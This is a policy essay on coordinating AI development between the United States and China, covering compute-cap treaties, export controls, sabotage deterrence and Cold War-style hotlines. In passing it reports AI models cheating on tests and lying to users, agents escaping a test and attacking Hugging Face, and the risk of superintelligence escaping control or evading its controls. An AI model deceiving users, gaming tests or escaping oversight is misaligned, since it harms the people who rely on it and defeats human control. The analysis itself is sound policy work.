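People who want to limit AI capability think that if the makers of superintelligence couldn't control it, an agreement on how governments may use it would achieve little, because the governments wouldn't be deciding what it did. Similarly, two countries that each keep a deadly virus in a laboratory could sincerely promise never to use it as a weapon, but the promise wouldn't help anybody if the virus got out. On this view, the safe course would be not to build superintelligence until somebody knew how to control it.

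This is the best argument for a mutual limit, and it depends on the claim about control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) defend that claim for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that a modern model's behaviour comes from a training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Current models also cheat on tests and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it.

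These failures show that today's methods are unreliable, but they don't show that a much stronger system would act against people. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at everything. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is more than enough to justify a halt, though someone who put the chance at one in a million might reasonably disagree.

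In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites the institute's own polling, in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute objected that a ban would hand China an enormous advantage. That is a strong objection to a ban in the United States alone, but it is weaker if the ban also covers China. The statement also leaves open who would decide that scientists agree, and what would happen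 to a country that refused to stop.

### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

The MIRI draft answers those questions in detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the system from day to day. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training one. They therefore limit the computation that goes into training, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

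| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

By the end of 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company short of chips, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The ban would start below that level. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, since many are free to download and nobody could recall them, but developers couldn't improve them much with further training.

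Governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check their use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist would be unlikely to break the ban by accident, and anyone cheating with one small hidden cluster would make slow progress.

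The draft treaty would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or cheaper to train, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their treaty would delay useful technology, give up the American lead and increase state surveillance of researchers. They think superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because it could put enormous power into the hands of perhaps ten people. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving control problems over many years, which might take decades.

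Any signatory with credible evidence of a banned project could act against it, even in a country that had never signed. The signatory would normally start with sanctions, but could resort to cyberattacks or airstrikes on data centres. The other signatories would promise not to retaliate.

This might work against a small country, but the United States and China would find it much harder to enforce the treaty against each other. Both would have to approve a surprise inspection, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own spies. If they found evidence of a violation, it would have to choose between imposing sanctions, leaving the treaty and attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty. They suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full limits.

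### Could self-interest lead two rivals to stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, published in May 2026, uses a mathematical model to argue that two selfish states might both choose a moratorium. Each state decides once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control, which is a catastrophe for everyone. There is no such risk if a state pauses and still wins.

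A safe victory is worth 1 point. In the harshest version of the model, where the winner takes everything, a rival's safe victory is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be any size, since human extinction would be much worse than losing to China or the United States. When the states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Putting different values of C into the formulas gives these average payoffs for each state:

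| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | no amount is enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | none |

At a cost of 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. Above about 1.6, they are in an assurance game, so a mutual pause can hold if they trust each other enough. Above about 8.9, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races. The required trust falls quickly as the perceived danger grows, so leaders who came to fear superintelligence itself might stop racing even if they trusted each other no more than before.

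The threshold for a mutual pause also falls if the prize for winning is smaller or success is less certain. Shrinking the prize by 30 percent lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, and doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty has nearly the same effect.

The result changes when one state has a clear lead. Suppose that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused, and that the cost of catastrophe is 3. The leader will pause even if its rival races, because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning and avoids the risk of causing a disaster itself. The rival will race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. It will join a pause only if the cost is at least about 3.6. An American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

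The model's main weakness is its definition of a pause. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, and that superintelligence is perfectly safe. The model therefore compares fast, risky development with slow, safe development. Under a real ban, neither state would get superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and the model has no payoff for that outcome. It also assumes that pausing removes all the danger, which nobody knows how to do.

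*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* lists other simplifications, including that there are only two states, that each makes a single choice, and that both face the same cost of catastrophe. In practice, leaders act on what they believe that cost to be. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, which would put him at the top of the table or outside its range.

As evidence that concern is growing, the paper cites a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that November, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump had cancelled the order more than a year before the paper appeared. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban. Their affiliation may have influenced their view that concern is growing, but it doesn't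 affect the algebra.

### How the naval powers limited battleships

Rivals have accepted limits below what they already had. At Washington in 1922, the United States and Britain agreed to limit their battleship fleets to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. As Scher and colleagues note, the five powers scrapped dozens of large warships, which the treaty listed by name. They also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and no new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

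The treaty ended an expensive contest that the United States, Britain and Japan were about to intensify. It suited all three, since Britain was in debt, Congress was reluctant to pay for a bigger fleet, and Japan could not have matched the Americans for long. It also helped that battleships were easy to count and took years to build.

Competition then moved to ships that the treaty hardly restricted. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a navy could have. All five navies built cruisers up to the permitted size, so the maximum became the standard. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser numbers. The London treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. But many Japanese officers had resented their navy's lower ratio from the start, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would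 leave the treaty system. The Washington limits expired at the end of 1936.

The treaty limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but it let navies convert into carriers some big hulls they would otherwise have scrapped. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* began as battlecruisers. Carriers mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war, so the treaty had placed its strictest limits on a weapon that was becoming less important.

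A compute treaty could fail in a similar way. If it limited only training, companies could put more computing power into running their models. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models give better answers when they work on a question for longer. Armies could also concentrate on small, specialised systems that guide drones or missiles and might need very little computing power to train. Neither approach would necessarily lead to superintelligence, so a ban could still serve its main purpose while military competition continued.

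An AI treaty would also have to settle how much capability each country may have. Scher and colleagues propose the same training limit for everyone. This spares China the insult of a lower limit, but the United States would sacrifice more, because an equal limit takes away much of the benefit of having more chips.

### Why a compute cap wears away

A 35,000-ton battleship in 1936 was still a 35,000-ton battleship, even if it was better than one from 1922. Ten thousand times as much skill would not have made it as useful as a whole fleet. With AI, better methods can substitute for a great deal of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year. If that continued, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would soon allow much more capable models:

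| Years after signing | What 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve, in FLOP at the original efficiency | Limit needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After two years, developers could legally do nine times as much. If the coalition lowered the limit to compensate, the limit would fall to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in a week, and the draft treaty would not monitor a group of chips that small. The treaty would then have to cover ever smaller computers, and eventually perhaps ordinary ones. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well.

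The rate of efficiency improvement is too uncertain for any single number to be reliable enough to write into a treaty. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that range would multiply the effective computation a fixed cap allows by anywhere from about 3 to about 28. Their data covered language models from 2012 to 2023, before the first reasoning models. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would multiply it by about 16 over two years.

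Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues credit one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Negotiators couldn't have prepared for a jump like that with a schedule of gradually falling limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either didn't, the old limit would return and continue to become less effective.

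These figures may overstate how quickly a cap would fail, because past improvements came from a growing industry that tested its ideas in large experiments. With small training runs and little investment, researchers would probably find fewer improvements. But many discoveries need only a few people and modest equipment, and a state that wanted to cheat could let those people carry on in secret.

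### Keeping chips from a rival

American export controls don't require Beijing's consent. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rules relied partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 of these. In October 2023 the department switched to measuring a chip's computing power relative to its area, and widened the controls to catch shipments through other countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

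The Biden administration went further in its last days, issuing rules for chip sales almost everywhere and for the files that make up the most advanced AI models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued that the rules would keep the best AI technology away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rules.

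A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule, which is meant to narrow the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

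That allowance is quite large. A Chinese company could rent enough chips without a licence to reach the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban about once a month, since 758 H100s running at half their maximum speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in that time. The rule would still hinder training of the largest models, which need far more computation. The Commerce Department adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid the limit simply by dividing one big job among them.

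The National Law Review notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese customers. Suppliers must find out who those customers are, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to tell them, officials will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Any shipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the recipient has American headquarters. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need one, except for deals among preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Officials will decide applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports, so the rule could turn out strict or lenient.

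### Do chip controls make anyone safer?

Supporters hope the controls will preserve a safe lead. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still finish first. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, a leader takes more care when its rival is further behind. But a lead makes people safer only if somebody uses it for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic used some of theirs in the summer of 2026, when they paused parts of their training for a few weeks. The American government has made no plan to use the lead this way, and Trump talks about extending it.

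The controls also give Washington something to bargain with. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they owned at least half. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, recounts that the department suspended the change for a year after trade talks with China. This shows that export controls can be useful in a negotiation, but not that they can secure restraint on AI, since the talks were about trade. Bargaining with the controls also conflicts with using them to limit capability. If Washington allows chip sales in return for a concession, the controls no longer limit what China can build with those chips, but if it will never allow the sales, Beijing has nothing to gain by offering a concession.

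The main argument against the controls is that they confirm China's fear of containment and speed up its efforts to do without American technology. The evidence that they confirm the fear is fairly good, since Chinese officials and state media cite them as proof that Washington wants to contain China. The controls also seem to have accelerated a push for self-reliance that was already under way. The strongest evidence of that push is Beijing's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200, which show that China wanted its own supply even when it could buy a better American chip.

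Whether the controls are worthwhile despite this drawback depends partly on how soon very powerful AI arrives. If it is three years away, slowing China now could be decisive, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 would come too late to matter. If it is fifteen years away, the controls may only delay China until it has a complete chip industry of its own. For this reason, officials who expect AGI soon tend to find the controls more attractive, regardless of what they think of Xi.

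Controls could also make a mutual limit harder to reach. Scher and colleagues' treaty relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes new ones easy to track. That would be much harder for outsiders if controls led China to build a separate supply chain. And in the May 2026 model, a state that falls further behind must fear catastrophe more before it will join a pause. On the other hand, controls leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find later. It is unclear how these effects balance out, but American officials could at least offer to relax the controls in return for a verified limit, which would give Beijing a reason not to see them as permanent containment.

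### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a limit that needs neither a treaty nor an embargo. They argue that a state close to sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned Congress about Chinese AI, and Wang had taken out the advertisement urging Trump to win the "AI War".

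A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly damage the training, then attack openly with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centre or its power supply. This threat should deter both sides from making such a bid. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) identify one activity that should provoke sabotage: a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They think this is the most likely way for a state to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or to lose control of its AI.

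Hendrycks and Khoja also think that some form of MAIM will exist whether anyone plans it or not. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and the biggest data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they would be hard to bury. States have sabotaged threatening projects before. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to make the threat more predictable by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack, starting any attack with mild sabotage, and letting each other see more of their work.

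But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. An American president considering bombing a Chinese data centre would have to think about Chinese missiles, and a threat he probably wouldn't carry out may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the milder steps would still slow the rival down and show how seriously others took the matter. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but less so as companies improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

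The scheme also depends on accurate beliefs about progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that there must be a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI treaty, thinks AIs might get from automated research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years. Even with years to spare, a government could overestimate a rival's progress, as American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force, and might attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence.

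Some critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would change a determined state's mind. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that such a state might as well try, because sabotage would only make it lose the programme it would lose anyway by stopping voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions. But a state that only feared attack would protect its data centres too, so its rivals could easily mistake defence for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal that states avoid protecting their projects too heavily would help prevent this mistake, if states were willing to leave their most valuable computers open to attack.

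Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, there is less need for sabotage. By contrast, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the prize for reaching AGI first would be so large that deterrence would not stop either government from rushing out an unsafe system before the other could.

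Both objections depend on how much the winner would gain, which governments may be able to influence. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI, much as Cold War planners made sure that their missiles could survive a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, together with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war. Neither approach would cap what China or the United States can build, and resilience would be little help against a superintelligence that nobody controlled. But a government that expected to survive its rival's success would have less reason to race, and less reason to bomb a data centre because of an uncertain intelligence report.

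## What is the case for coordinating conduct instead?

Caps, embargoes and threats of sabotage are all meant to stop someone from building more capable AI, which makes them hard to agree on or dangerous to impose. An agreement on conduct requires less. Two neighbours who can't agree on how many dogs each may keep can still promise to shut their gates and to call if a dog gets out. People who favour this approach expect the worst trouble between states to begin with an accident or a misreading, and they think governments can guard against both while continuing to compete.

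### What rivals can agree on

A hotline lets the leaders of two governments reach each other quickly in a crisis. It is meant to change what one government believes about whether the other intended a particular event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 75 percent sure its rival will hold back, a little above the two-thirds it needed in the first assurance game. Then AI agents from the rival's country attack its power grid. A racing rival would launch such an attack 30 percent of the time, and a restrained one would let it happen by accident 10 percent of the time. A deliberate attack and an accident are now equally likely, since 0.25 × 0.3 and 0.75 × 0.1 both equal 0.075. The government's confidence that its rival is restrained falls to 50 percent, which is below two-thirds, so it races.

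Now suppose the rival calls within the hour and sends computer logs showing that the agents escaped from a test. If an innocent rival could produce such logs 80 percent of the time and a guilty one could forge them 20 percent of the time, the government's confidence in the rival's innocence recovers to 80 percent and it holds back. If a guilty rival could forge them as often as an innocent one could produce them, the call would make no difference. A hotline for AI therefore needs engineers at both ends who have agreed beforehand what evidence would convince them.

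Governments can agree to report incidents to each other without waiting for a complaint. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Silence after such a promise looks suspicious, so a government that has had an accident has a reason to report it quickly. But it can only report accidents it knows about, and most AI accidents happen inside companies.

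A promise to keep people in charge of major military decisions, like the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024, concerns how much human control a rival will give up for speed. If both sides believed the promise, neither would have to automate for fear that the other was doing so. But outsiders can't see whether an officer who approves a strike has thought about it or just accepted the machine's recommendation.

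Other measures concern beliefs about a rival's progress and caution. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania and the RAND Corporation, includes differing views on how dangerous a fast race would be. In it, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, suggests that countries give notice before they release major models, visit each other's laboratories and let their safety teams talk regularly. With notice, a government wouldn't be surprised by newspaper reports of a rival's progress. If countries exchanged test methods and Chinese researchers reported that a model couldn't help anybody make a pathogen, Americans would know how they had tested it.

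States can also prohibit particular uses, such as attacks on the computers that control each other's nuclear weapons. Such bans are meant to change beliefs about priorities, and they work best if the victim would notice a breach. Brundage would extend the norms against chemical and biological weapons to the help that AI models give people. One standard he suggests is that getting a dangerous ability out of a model should cost more than getting it some other way. If a criminal could hire a corrupt chemist for $50,000, tricking the model into doing the chemist's job should cost him more than that.

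Joint safety research could change what both governments believe about the technology itself. If American and Chinese scientists together watched a model evade its controls, neither government could easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. In the moratorium model described earlier, leaders who expect a worse catastrophe need less trust before they will pause. One alarming joint experiment might therefore do more to bring about a pause than several summits, though a reassuring one could make a pause less likely.

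### Two precedents from the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Khrushchev suggesting a way out. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. Each promised to keep its end working at all hours and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. They used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders talking through interpreters might misunderstand each other. Operators tested the line every hour.

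The best evidence that the hotline helped comes from the Six-Day War of June 1967, when President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to exchange about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. Israel called the attack a mistake. Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and told Kosygin why they were flying towards the fighting, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

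Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria. In 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. So a hotline doesn't guarantee that the other side will be honest, or that it will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

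The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with behaviour that had already caused accidents. American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other at close range, and their captains sometimes steered at each other to see who would turn away first. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier.

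Under the agreement, ships had to stay out of the other navy's formations, keep a safe distance while watching it and signal before they manoeuvred nearby. Crews could no longer aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and pilots could no longer stage mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were much less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The improvement in relations during the 1970s may explain some of the decline, but by 1985 relations had been bad for years and the officers were still meeting.

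The agreement didn't cover submerged submarines, because their movements were too secret, and they went on colliding. It also couldn't prevent deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to push them out of waters Moscow claimed. An AI agreement might have similar gaps, with companies reporting their escaped agents while armed forces kept quiet about their own.

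Meanwhile, the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963, the year of the hotline agreement, to about 40,000 in 1986. The hotline and the naval agreement made it less likely that a misunderstanding would start a war, but neither reduced the number of weapons or their destructive power.

### Why start with conduct?

Governments can agree on conduct without counting software. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so an inspector who saw enough to confirm that a state was obeying a limit would also see its military and commercial secrets. They would rather have a "cartel" of leading states and companies mark military AI as military, with watermarks, special hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and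 keep access to valuable markets. But a state that wanted to surprise its rivals could leave the mark off, so marking seems better suited to preventing honest confusion than to catching cheats.

Agreements on conduct also let the leading country keep its lead, which makes them easier for the United States to accept. Trump agreed to an AI incident channel in the same month that he refused to slow AI development. These agreements also don't require the trailing country to accept a permanently lower limit, like the one Japan accepted in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and came to resent.

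Hotlines and notices also deal with accidents that could happen now. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control or the American government had attacked. Faster systems would leave them less time to decide. Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anybody understands it, much as trading programs helped to crash the American stock market within minutes in 2010. He warns that even a hotline may be too slow unless governments prepare in advance.

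In the same collection, James Fearon gives rivals another reason to cooperate. He thinks AGI won't let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack. The attacker couldn't rehearse realistically, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. If he is right, the United States and China have less to gain from racing than they think, and both have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

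Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is not in any country's own interest. They think a race would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leave safety researchers too little time to be effective. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. In their view, cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits people hope to get from racing, with much less danger.

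If governments see the payoffs this way, they are in an assurance game, and reassurance may be enough to stop them from racing. This argument depends heavily on doubt that the first country to build AGI will rule the others. An official who believes it will has no reason to relax just because governments have reliable ways to communicate.

Reassurance also has to address what rivals can do and how they would interpret each other's actions in a crisis. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure of their rivals' capabilities and assume the worst. She concludes that fast development might be safer than slow, provided governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. She also proposes that the United States and China run separate crisis simulations with shared protocols,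 so each government could see how the other might interpret a blockade or a sanction. She concedes that a country that became more transparent alone could put itself at a disadvantage.

Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger because it tempts companies to cut corners. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

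The racing models described earlier support Brundage on this point. When rivals can see that they are close, each has more reason to skip precautions. Openness that calmed two governments could therefore make their companies more reckless. Sharing information about accidents and safety methods carries less of this risk than publishing who is ahead.

### What can go wrong with agreements on conduct

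Two governments racing to build the most powerful AI can both want to avoid an accidental war, even if their race is a prisoner's dilemma that talk can't stop. The United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline while they built tens of thousands of warheads. Determined competitors therefore have a good reason to keep a hotline, though it won't end the competition.

People who fear superintelligence object that dangerous systems would still get built under coordination. Supporters of coordination can reply that joint research might make those systems easier to control, and that better security might keep them out of the wrong hands. Brundage suggests a minimum standard of information security for perhaps the five to ten most capable projects. He thinks countries would generally prefer that their rivals' AI be secure against theft, as they would with nuclear weapons. But if nobody can control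 a superintelligence, an agreement to report its escape is of little use. The case for limiting capability would then still hold, and coordination could at best help governments agree on a limit.

Trailing rivals may also use talks to catch up, because safety research can have commercial value. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly from researchers interested in safety and later helped make chatbots popular. Negotiators can reduce this risk by sharing ways to test a model but not ways to train one. Some leaks would even benefit Americans, who would be safer if Chinese companies learned to stop their agents from escaping.

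The last worry is that talks will replace stronger measures, because a politician who has announced a hotline can claim to have dealt with the problem. The Cold War record is mixed, but in two cases modest agreements didn't get in the way of more ambitious ones. Less than two months after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American and Soviet officials signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before their leaders signed the first limits on strategic missiles.

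The test ban supports this case less well. It removed the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public, but testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement that prevented the most visible accidents could similarly reduce the pressure on governments to limit the systems themselves.

### Slowing down if others do

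Some people want limits but think coordination has to come first. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They believed their companies were close to automating AI research and might then improve their models faster than anybody could understand or control them. According to the text that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to set the pace together.

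The letter's signatories asked for the ability to brake if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but did not ask for a pause. The article also notes that they disagree among themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that it did not define how to slow down. This vagueness probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

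The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but an executive who says "I will slow down if the others do" could also be in an assurance game. He would then need only to be confident that the others will keep their word, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma he would gain by cheating while they kept it, so someone would have to enforce the deal. Ways to monitor and control the pace of research would be useful in both cases, which is one reason to develop them before settling which game the companies are in.

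Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, had argued in an earlier essay that even slowing AI substantially was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. He changed his mind in September because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what could go wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But he believes an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the danger.

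Amodei first proposes that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees, much as supervisors work inside some banks. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He doesn't insist on a strict order for these steps.

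The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by refusing to sell China advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised copying of American models.

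Amodei kept to these terms in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supports working with China on safety but also "holding the line on export controls". He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes American laws with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Trump rejected the call to slow down, but he and Amodei agree that China must not catch up. Trump has been more relaxed about preventing it. He allowed the H200 sales and, NDTV reports, had not sanctioned Chinese companies for systematically copying American models. One reason for caution is that Beijing could retaliate by cutting off rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. The US government was more receptive to outside evaluators than to a slowdown. Amodei notes that the voluntary accord Trump and six technology companies signed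 in September recommends similar steps.

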